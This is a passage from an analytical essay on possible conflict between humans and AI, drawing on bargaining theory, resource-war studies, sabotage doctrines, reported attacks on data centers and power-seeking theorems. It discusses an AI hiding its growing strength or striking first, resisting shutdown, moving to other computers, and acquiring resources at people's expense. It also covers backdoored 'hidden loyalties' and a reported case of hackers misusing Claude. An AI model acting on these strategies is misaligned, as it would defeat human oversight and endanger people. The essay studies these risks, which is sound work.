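The motive for a preventive attack depends heavily on the numbers. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 50%, they would need 0.88 in the first period, which the AI could give them. With the other figures unchanged, attacking is worthwhile only if their chance will drop below 35%. It is also not worthwhile if a war would destroy more than about 29% of the stock, or if humans have less than about a 73% chance of winning today. So humans would have to be confident that they could win a war now while destroying fairly little of the stock, and equally sure that they were about to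 lose their advantage.

An AI that worked this out would expect humans to attack. Waiting for the attack is worth 0.32 to the AI. If surprise would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 40%, striking first is worth 0.64, so the AI would try to strike before the humans did. If surprise brought no advantage, the AI would gain nothing by striking first and would do better to hide its growing strength.

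An advantage from striking first can make a peaceful split harder to reach, even when neither side is growing stronger. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two sides are equal and a war would destroy 20% of the stock. If whoever attacks first has a 60% chance of winning, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. If the attacker has a 65% chance, no peaceful split is stable. Fearon doubts that this has caused wars by itself. European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of striking first in 1914, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. The advantage might be greater between humans and AI, because people who moved first could cut the AI's power before it copied itself elsewhere, and an AI that moved first could copy itself before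 people cut its power.

Goldstein expects AI's power to keep growing. Systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power to train them. AI can also help design better AI, which might speed up the process. He considers sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous, citing a later paper in which Fearon argued that rational sides can keep adjusting their bargain when power shifts gradually. An expected jump would be more dangerous than a surprise one, because people can launch a preventive attack only if they see the jump coming. They might see it coming if, for instance, a company announced when it would finish training a much stronger system.

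People are building the rising side themselves, unlike Sparta, which watched Athens rise. They buy AI's chips and pay for its training, so they could keep their advantage by stopping, and they would lose much less that way than in a war. Goldstein therefore recommends limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. But a company or country that stopped alone might fall behind its human rivals. The AI could also limit itself. Fearon points out that a rising country can have good reason to give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In the example, a peaceful deal would be possible if the AI could guarantee humans at least a 35% chance of winning any later war.

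Whether an AI could give such a guarantee is an open question. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make believable commitments that humans cannot, for example by changing their own goals and letting others inspect the result. That would help a great deal in the two-period example, where the AI's promise is the one that matters. But the model is about AIs bargaining with each other, and people may be less able to check what an AI has done to itself. The ability to commit can also prevent a deal. If one side has irrevocably committed to taking 70% and the other to taking 50%, they cannot agree, even though both would have preferred a deal.

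Historians have found preventive motives in many human wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Yet Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that such motives are rarely enough on their own.

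This evidence comes from a list of wars, so it leaves out the rising powers that nobody attacked. Without counting those, we can't say how often a shift in power leads to war. A preventive attack can also stop far short of war. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 strike on a single installation, an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

### When the resource is also a source of power

Some resources make their owner stronger in the next dispute. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and a destructive war followed. Fearon uses this case to show that a small concession can be unacceptable if it weakens the side that makes it. Baliga and Sjöström call a similar problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone.

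An AI that received more computing power could run more copies of itself or train a better successor, and could then demand still more. People who would otherwise be willing to spare the computers might refuse for this reason. They would not have this worry if the AI wanted the same amount of electricity to cool a warehouse.

Goldstein makes a related argument that letting an AI improve itself would make it stronger, while accepting an off switch would make it weaker. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI. That seems too pessimistic. In Fearon's account, concessions that shift power lead to war only if even the smallest possible one greatly changes the odds of victory. Baliga and Sjöström describe models in which a series of short-term deals keeps the peace, provided that power rises gradually with wealth and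 the side receiving the payments can keep short-term promises. People could hand over computers a few at a time and stop if the AI broke its word. An off switch is harder to split into small concessions because it either works or it doesn't.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third obstacle has more to do with how far a war would go than with whether it would start. He describes a stag hunt in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

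The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often agree on limits without talking, by settling on a *focal point*, a limit so conspicuous that each expects the other to notice it. A coastline can serve as one, and so can the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits tend to last when both sides would suffer without them. For instance, a country may spare its enemy's cities because it wants the enemy to spare its own.

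Goldstein thinks humans and AI would have few such limits. An AI may have no cities, and if any AI system can join the fighting, none of them are clearly civilians. People therefore couldn't offer to spare AI civilians in return for the safety of their own. Some data centers are in cities, so an attack on an AI could kill many people. Distance would also offer less protection, because an army weakens as it moves farther from home but software may not. As one remedy, Goldstein borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a list of reprisals in advance, with each human city matched to a particular group of computers.

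The lack of limits could make people and AI more careful about starting a war. If they expect a total war to destroy 60% of the stock of resources instead of 20%, the bargaining range becomes three times as wide. That helps only if both sides think before they act. If an attempted shutdown or a cyberattack started a small conflict, neither side would know where the other meant to stop. Goldstein adds that AI might force people to decide very quickly, which leads to more errors, and that leaders might use AI as a scapegoat.

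### How often countries fight over resources

Human history can help us check whether valuable resources lead to wars. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2013) studied 606 pairs of countries between 1946 and 2008 that shared a border or were separated by no more than 400 miles of water. Oil is easier to seize when it lies close to the border, so if countries fight for oil, they should fight more often when it is nearby. The study measured the distance from each country's oil and gas fields to the other country, and counted the years in which the pair fought a war or used force in a smaller clash.

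Pairs of countries without oil had a 3.1% chance of conflict in a given year. If one country had oil right at the border, the chance was 11.6%. If its oil was as far from the border as possible, the risk was about the same as with no oil. When both countries had oil, the difference in its distance from the border mattered. The risk was 8.6% if one country's oil was at the border and the other's was far away, but 4.1% if both had oil at the same moderate distance.

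These estimates allow for wealth, military strength, trade and lasting differences between individual countries. When Caselli and colleagues also allowed for lasting differences between pairs of countries, most of the effects kept their direction but were no longer statistically significant, because too few borders changed and too few countries found new oil. Most of the conflicts they counted were fairly small. Full wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year, made up 0.4% of the observations, compared with 5.2% for lesser uses of force. Their theory also assumes that bargaining has already failed, so the study is good evidence that a resource within easy reach increases the temptation to fight, but it does not explain why the two countries failed to make a deal.

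Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, examined why particular conflicts began. Between 1912 and 2010, countries fought 180 times over territory that contained oil or gas, or that they believed did. She found no major war that a country had launched simply to get oil. About 20 of the conflicts were what she calls "oil spats", which were brief, mostly without deaths, and never escalated.

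The hardest case for this view is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Meierding accepts that Iraq wanted to limit Kuwait's oil production to raise prices. But she concludes from captured Iraqi records that Saddam Hussein believed the United States was using low oil prices to bring him down, and saw conquest as his only remaining way to survive. Similarly, an AI might take over a power station because people were about to switch it off, though to observers it would look as if the AI just wanted more electricity.

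The two studies conflict less than they seem to, though they disagree about motives. Caselli and colleagues found that oil near a border makes clashes more frequent, and Meierding found that such clashes hardly ever become wars over oil. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the concluding chapter of Meierding's book, warns that correlations cannot separate fighting for oil from fighting in places that happen to have it. The distance measurements partly answer this objection, but people may quarrel over a border region for many reasons. Meierding also defines oil wars strictly. Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies for oil in 1941, but she doesn't count this as an oil war because Japan was already at war in China and needed the fuel for that war.

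In *Claimability in International Relations*, Kikuta (2026) used records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells to compare places before and after a discovery. Kikuta found that fuel discoveries increased conflict between states only in areas that more than one state could claim. In *Resources and Territorial Claims*, Lee argues that oil and minerals can even make a state less willing to claim a territory, because people at home worry about who would benefit.

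How much of this applies to AI depends on why countries hold back. Meierding gives mostly practical reasons. An invasion can damage the oil wells, the local population may resist, other countries may retaliate, and foreign companies may refuse to invest. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* adds that countries can usually buy oil more cheaply than they can conquer it. An AI with no legal right to own anything can't buy electricity for itself. It might also take over a data center through the center's software without damaging the building, and it would not need foreign investors. But people could cut off the power and repairs that a stolen data center needs to keep running.

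Kikuta's result is harder to apply, since no border separates the resources of humans from those of AI. One could argue that an AI has nothing to claim, because all of the world's data centers belong to people or their organizations. An AI might well treat the computers it runs on as its own, though, and then every shutdown would be a dispute over territory. Wars between countries are therefore weak evidence about how often humans and AI would fight. Their history does show that a valuable and scarce resource is not enough to cause a major war, since countries have wanted each other's oil for a century and have usually found cheaper ways to get it. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* cites a similar finding about water, over which countries fought seven skirmishes and no wars between 1918 and 1994.

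Meierding also warns that belief in resource wars could become self-fulfilling. Governments that expect others to grab oil may restrict trade to protect their own supplies, until some country has to fight to get oil. Similarly, people convinced that AI will seize their electricity might deny it any peaceful way to get some.

### Who would be bargaining

All of these models treat humans as one party and AI as another, but companies and governments compete with each other, and AI systems might too. Goldstein replies that his analysis applies to any AI or group of AIs powerful enough to fight a human state, including an alliance of different systems. Cooperation among AIs might begin with strikes at companies that use AI workers and eventually lead to shared funds and forces for mutual protection. Even AIs without a government of their own could fight a guerrilla war inside a weak state.

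That account reasonably explains how AIs could become a party to a war, but not whether anyone could make peace with them. A deal with one AI does not bind the next, and a promise from one company does not bind its competitors, so having many parties could make the commitment problem worse. Having many parties also weakens the argument that humans would launch a preventive attack, because each government would prefer others to bear the burden of the attack, and a country whose own AI was ahead might see it as an ally against its rivals. The AIs would have trouble coordinating too. Schelling observed that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot act together, and Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs to make joint action harder for them.

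Another objection is that a vastly stronger AI would not bother to bargain. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1% of the resources, the model implies that both sides would do better with a deal that gives the AI about 98% to 99% and humans the rest. But the AI would save so little by avoiding war that it might lose more by negotiating. That is why Goldstein limits his theory to AI with roughly human-level power. If AI passed through that stage within a few months, there would be little time to make a deal, and the result would depend mostly on what the AI wanted and whether it still needed people.

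A more hopeful objection is that groups with opposed goals often live side by side without fighting. Rival companies rarely destroy each other's property, and most neighboring countries are at peace in most years. Even in the riskiest group that Caselli and colleagues studied, about 88% of years passed without a conflict. Goldstein attributes such peace to conditions that took humans a long time to develop. Human enemies usually know each other's record in past wars and can recognize the same limits, and their relative power has changed more slowly than he expects it to change with AI.

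Kikuta suggests instead that most countries are at peace with each other because they have no serious dispute to begin with. If so, their peaceful record reflects how few disputes they have more than how well rivals settle them. Peace between people and AI would then depend largely on whether they could avoid disputes. That would be difficult for an AI that runs on a company's computers, especially if the company wants them back.

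## People who would plan an attack on AI, or with it

A company that retires an AI, or a government that fails to reach a deal with one, may start a conflict unintentionally, but other people might plan one. Since the late 1980s, writers have described wars, sabotage and coups that people would carry out because of AI or by using it, and in 2025 and 2026 a few people attacked AI companies and their data centers. In almost all of these plans and attacks, the opponents are other people rather than an AI.

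### A war over whether to build superior machines

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis (1990) expected engineers to be able to build brain-like computers within one or two generations. His later paper *The Artilect War* forecasts a world war over whether to go further and build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans. A group he calls the Cosmists want to build artilects, partly out of something like religious feeling. The Terrans want to stop the Cosmists, because an artilect might regard humans as pests and wipe them out. A third group, the Cyborgs, hope to become artilects, and the Terrans would consider them enemies too.

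De Garis expects the Terrans to strike first against their human opponents, the Cosmists, because they would lose if they waited until artilects existed. He thinks they would accept the deaths of a few million Cosmists to save billions of other people. As the debate turned violent, people would assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn robot factories. Later, the Terrans would seize a world government and begin a purge. The Cosmists would have seen this coming and armed themselves, and the war would kill billions.

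The Terrans fight this war to prevent artilects from ever existing, so artilects take no part in it. The two sides disagree about whether humanity should risk its survival, and neither wants the other's land or energy.

De Garis offers little evidence for the forecast. He gets the death toll by extending the trend from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead) through the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). That trend might suggest how deadly another major war would be, but not whether anyone would fight one over AI. To show how divided people are, he relies on votes at his lectures, where 40% to 60% of the audience usually favors building artilects. These votes are weak evidence that opponents of the technology would kill its supporters.

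### States that would sabotage a rival's AI

Governments have better means of attack than a political movement, and perhaps a stronger motive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a country racing to build a superintelligent AI. That country would endanger every other country if it lost control of the AI, and might be able to dominate them all if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project whether or not the AI turns out to be misaligned.

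Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of hostile acts that starts with spying on the developers. Hackers or insiders might then corrupt the training data or make chips fail, so that the finished AI performs poorly and nobody can be sure why. If that didn't work, a rival could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or the power supply, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid it.

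They argue that this standoff already exists, because a large AI project is hard to hide or protect. Missiles can reach any data center above ground. An underground one can take three to five times as long to build, which gives rivals years to sabotage the construction. A government that knows this should hesitate before trying to pull ahead.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, the standoff is stable only if countries can see and disrupt each other's progress, and these conditions may not last. Both are probably easy while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but would become harder if it needed far fewer. Security would also have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing an AI but weak enough to let foreign governments in, which is a narrow range.

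History offers some evidence about how willing governments are to do this. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. But somebody did secretly sabotage Iran's nuclear program with the Stuxnet computer worm. Governments seem more willing to sabotage a project quietly than to bomb a great power.

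A ban on dangerous AI could lead to the same acts. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay in *Time*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban, even at the risk of a war between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that others had stopped. They expect that "without the threat of force", countries would break any such treaty.

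In all of these plans, governments attack a project that belongs to another government or its companies. They would be fighting over future power, and would destroy the computers instead of taking them. The AI might not be finished. But if the rival government had already lost control of its AI, the same attack would be a fight against the AI, because that government's surrender would not remove the danger. An AI that expected such a strike would have the same reason to act first as one that expected a shutdown.

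Governments can also stop a project without attacking anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and would place evaluators inside AI companies. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A company that disagreed with the government could presumably go to court, and nobody would have to guess whether a failed training run was an accident or an act of war. But a national law would not cover projects in other countries, which are the main targets of the plans for sabotage.

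### Leaders who need someone to blame

Goldstein describes how, as AI takes over more jobs, leaders might find it convenient to start a war against it to distract people from trouble at home. Some scholars explain Argentina's part in the Falklands War of 1982 in the same way. AI would be a tempting target because many people would see it as an outsider and because it would have taken some of the jobs. The conflict would then be about work and income, even if the AI wanted neither.

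The comparison is loose, because Argentina fought over islands that another country held, while many of the AI systems within a government's reach would belong to its own companies, and its own hospitals and banks might depend on them. A leader who needed someone to blame could tax the companies or accuse a foreign country's AI, at much less risk. Goldstein writes earlier in the paper that we can do little to speculate about the motives of particular future leaders, and the scapegoating argument is that kind of speculation. Still, the argument shows how people could start a conflict with an AI that had done nothing hostile.

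### Attacks on data centers and AI companies

The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 came from people who object to AI or to technology in general, and from armies at war.

According to Lubrano (2026), an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, France, in November 2025. In September 2026, vandals smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and damaged the building of an AI company nearby. Police thought about ten people took part. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that one of the slogans was "burn the data centers".

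The man accused of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026 carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges* (2026). Prosecutors allege that after throwing the firebomb, he went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had not been convicted when these accounts were published.

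If the allegations are true, the attack resembles the stage in de Garis's forecast at which people begin to assassinate the heads of AI companies. But it is weak evidence that the rest of his forecast will come true. The Counter Extremism Project cautions that the firebombing and the shooting at an Indianapolis politician's home that same month do not by themselves establish a unified movement. The extremists who target data centers also have a range of motives, including anti-technology, anti-government and environmental ideas, according to the researcher Jordyn Abrams, cited in a news report on the radio station WDBO's website. Few of these people seem to be acting out of fear of what an AI might choose to do.

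At least one military has attacked data centers for reasons that had little to do with AI. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking and other services. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, describes this as the first use of physical weapons against public cloud computing. It suggests that Iran wanted to hurt the United States and its Gulf allies, to probe or damage computing that might support enemy forces, and to disrupt daily life.

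In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed further strikes on an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. They called the strikes a response to the killing of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). US or Israeli forces had reportedly hit a data center in Tehran in March, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

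The war supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centers are easy to hit, but it casts doubt on their hope that governments could sabotage dangerous AI projects while sparing ordinary computing. Iran very probably did not know whether the buildings it struck were used for military work, and according to RUSI, armies have no reliable way to find out. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centers outside the region. A finished AI with copies in several countries could similarly keep running elsewhere after an attack on one site, though the attack might stop the training of a new AI there.

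Fear of AI is far more common than violence against it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That would be nearly 200 million adults, and only a handful of people have attacked anything. These polls measure worry, so they don't show how many people would support an attack on an AI or join one.

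Most opponents of data centers organize against them rather than attack them. The Soufan Center cites a count of hundreds of local opposition groups across 42 US states by the end of 2025. By mid-August 2026, according to Wilkins, opposition threatened some $130 billion of investment in US data centers. Organizing is therefore a better way to stop a data center than arson, at least for now.

Companies and governments could make violence more likely by how they respond. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as security threats. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports that talk of AI as inevitable can create desperation. That seems plausible, since people who think votes and protests are useless have less reason to stick to them. But there have been too few attacks to test it.

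### People who would use AI against other people

Someone who wanted power could direct an AI at human rivals instead of fighting it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need their consent.

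Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 1%. If perfectly obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 33%. Real commanders watch one another and tend to obey or refuse together, so replacing them would probably help the plotters less than this.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to get such obedience. A president or the head of an AI company could openly train AI systems to obey him or her above anyone else. A developer could also hide a loyalty inside an AI, which might pass it on to later systems it helps build. Even without special loyalty, a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

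To prevent coups carried out with AI, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers make AI refuse to help with them, check it for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among independent groups. If AI did refuse, AI soldiers could be harder to recruit for a coup than human ones, so AI doesn't have to weaken the protection that soldiers' refusal provides. But the people best placed to stage a coup with AI may also be the ones who decide what it will refuse to do.

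Altman has similarly warned that powerful AI could lead to a dystopian future if authority became concentrated in one person, company or country, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Powerful AI Could Become 'Extremely Dystopian'* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI surveillance might make a dictatorship impossible to overthrow.

No one is known to have used AI to stage a coup, but people have already used it to attack others. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state. They had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, against roughly 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though the hackers still made the main decisions. They had told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests.

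Armies use AI more openly. A RUSI publication mentions the US military's Maven Smart System and Israel's use of AI in Gaza. People disagree about whether such uses count as misuse, but in each case humans chose the enemy.

### Whether the conflict would continue without the people behind the AI

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the fighting would stop if the humans behind the AI abandoned their project or stopped giving orders. If it would, the conflict is between people, and AI is either the weapon or what they are fighting over. If the AI would keep fighting, the conflict is between humans and AI, no matter who started it.

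| Case | Who acts, and against what | If the people behind the AI withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| **De Garis's war** | Terrans attack Cosmists and Cyborgs | It would end, because nobody would be building artilects |
| **Sabotage, or a ban enforced by force** | Governments attack another country's AI project | It would end, unless that country had already lost control of its AI |
| **Scapegoating** | Leaders attack AI systems | It would continue only if the AI resisted |
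| **Iran's strikes** | Iran attacks data centers of US companies | The war would continue, but between states |
| **Hacking with Claude** | Hackers direct an AI at other organizations | It would end, because the hackers made the main decisions |
| **AI-enabled coup** | Plotters direct AI at a government and its citizens | It could continue if the AI went on enforcing their aims |

An AI can continue to cause harm without being a party to the conflict, just as a landmine can kill people after the army that laid it has gone home. The AI counts as a party if it would work around attempts to stop it, for example by moving to other computers.

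A conflict between humans can also become one between humans and AI over time. If AI police stand down when a dictator resigns, they were the dictator's weapon. But suppose the dictator ordered them to keep one party in power forever, and they go on arresting its opponents after the dictator is dead and the party has dissolved itself. People would then be in conflict with an AI, although humans started the conflict and the AI is doing what the dictator ordered.

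Sorting conflicts by who starts them is useful even though people build every AI. Some would object that humans therefore start every conflict that involves one, but we don't say that parents start the fights their grown children get into. If the objection means only that people built the AI, no event could count against it. It would be true whether people bombed a harmless AI or an AI attacked people who had left it alone, so it wouldn't help us predict or prevent either.

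The objection is more convincing as a point about responsibility. If a company's own tests showed that an AI would resist a shutdown, and the company released it anyway, the company would deserve much of the blame for what followed. "Humans caused it" becomes informative again when it refers to a particular decision, such as releasing that AI, because we can then ask whether a different decision would have prevented the conflict.

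Building or releasing an AI can occasionally be the first attack in a conflict between humans and AI. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the possibility that someone deliberately unleashes an AI to do harm. If the AI kept fighting after that person gave up, a human would clearly have started the conflict.

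## Why an AI might want more resources than its task requires

An AI with a harmless task might also cause a conflict that nobody planned, if it kept gathering energy and computers to do the task better. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and nothing like this happened. But Alpöge guided the work, while Minsky had in mind a machine that would pursue the proof alone, whatever the consequences.

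### The argument from instrumental goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any advanced AI would tend to protect itself, guard its goals against change, acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a "drive" he means a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it, so an AI could have one without feeling any urge. In 2012, Bostrom developed this idea into the *instrumental convergence* thesis. He argued that some things help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

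An AI might want extra matter, energy and computing power. It could turn matter into machines, run them on energy, and use computing power to plan. Even an AI with an admirable goal, such as curing cancer, might build laboratories over so much land that it damaged the living world. Bostrom argues that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants, so a very capable AI might not share people's reasons for stopping.

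The claim that extra resources would often be useful to an AI is easier to defend than Bostrom's forecast that it would try to get them. Most critics accept the claim, but they dispute whether the forecast follows and whether an AI would go far enough to endanger people. Usefulness also depends on the AI's goal. A second oven helps a baker who wants to sell as much bread as possible, but not one whose only loaf is already baking. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

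### An AI that strips a region it doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into mathematical form. They divide the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step the agent, which stands for the AI, chooses an action for each region and decides how to share out its resources. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent's score is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region:

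*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

Suppose people live in region *h*, and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that *U*ₕ is the same whatever happens there. The agent then has no reason to harm the region as an end in itself. But it may find what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it uses and some more. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

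Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the resources from a "cheap lunch" in region *h* would let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from *h*. This holds even if the agent cares a little about *h*. For example, if the best and worst states of *h* differ in value by 5, and the resources would add more than 5 elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

In a small version of their example, each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region *a*. It can burn a cell in either region, which ruins the cell for good and yields one unit of energy. Changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Region *a* starts as 0000, and people have arranged region *h* as 1010, a pattern they like. If the agent leaves *h* alone, it has to burn two cells of *a* to change the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four cells of *h* instead, it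 can change every cell of *a* and score 4.

People don't necessarily fare better if the agent cares about their region. If it valued each 1 in *h* twice as much as each 1 in *a*, it would burn cells in *a* and turn *h* into 1111, erasing the people's pattern even though their region remained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will use up a place it doesn't care about, and will remake a place if it cares about the wrong features of it.

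These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent always finds the best plan and knows exactly what its actions will do. It is not part of the world it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. Other agents appear only as predictable parts of a region, and the model can represent their resistance only by making actions there use more resources. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by taking longer. That last assumption fits an AI with a vast, long-term goal better than one with a short deadline.

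Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that nothing in the model explains why the agent would give the human region a low weight. The agent's designers choose the weights and could choose a high one. They could also have the AI estimate how likely people are to judge an action catastrophic, and rule out any action for which that probability exceeds some limit. This is a good reply to the claim that indifference is the normal case. But the people with the pattern 1010 needed more than a high weight, because the agent also had to value what they valued. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether developers can achieve that, and the theorems don't settle it.

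### What a theorem about power leaves open

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a more general result in 2021, which Thorstad also examines. Their agent moves between states and earns a reward in each. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible sets of rewards.

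Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three other states and stay there. If we assign four different rewards to the four final states at random, the highest reward will be reachable from the room three times out of four. So under most assignments of the rewards, the agent does best by staying switched on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, the first choice gives the agent at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards, and tends to be optimal.

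They conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Their theorem also concerns optimal policies, whereas training produces imperfect ones. It counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, although developers choose rewards for a purpose.

Thorstad shows how fragile such counting can be by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave. There it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland about 77% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep. If this reasoning is sound, developers have an easy way to keep an AI harmless. A reader might reject this conclusion because a clever AI would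 see that the ten states are much alike, but then counting states was a poor guide to the AI's behavior in the first place.

An AI that wants more power may not want so much that getting it would ruin anyone. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone forecasting a catastrophe has to show that an AI would lack comparable scruples or override them. Thorstad finds it odd to assume that an AI could outwit humanity yet be too simple to respond to reasons against doing so. However, an AI could understand those reasons without acting on them, just as a swindler can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it.

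### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if something would be useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because the effort required outweighs what the money is worth to him. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and build a better computer on the way to the shop.

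To see whether such cases are typical, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. When this agent faces a single choice between two actions, it is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them is seizing a power station. In more complicated choices, Gallow finds that the agent leans toward actions with more predictable results, toward keeping its present desires, and toward actions that leave it more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the tendency to keep present desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

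The preference for later choices looks most like a desire for power. An agent with random desires that can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others will probably wait, because today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favorite. But Gallow shows that this preference can lead the agent into danger. If surviving each round of Russian roulette brings another choice, while playing safe ends the game, the agent will probably pull the trigger. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

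Gallow's result depends largely on how he assigns the agent's desires. He lets the agent care about how it gets a result as well as the result itself, and he picks the value of each combination independently. The agent might therefore value a billion digits of pi calculated with a stolen power station far less, or far more, than the same digits calculated without one. An AI that cared only about the number of digits would value both equally, and the power station would help it. Companies mostly want AI that cares about results. Gallow gives good reason to reject the claim that nearly every possible mind would seek resources, but his result is a weaker guide to the minds that companies will build.

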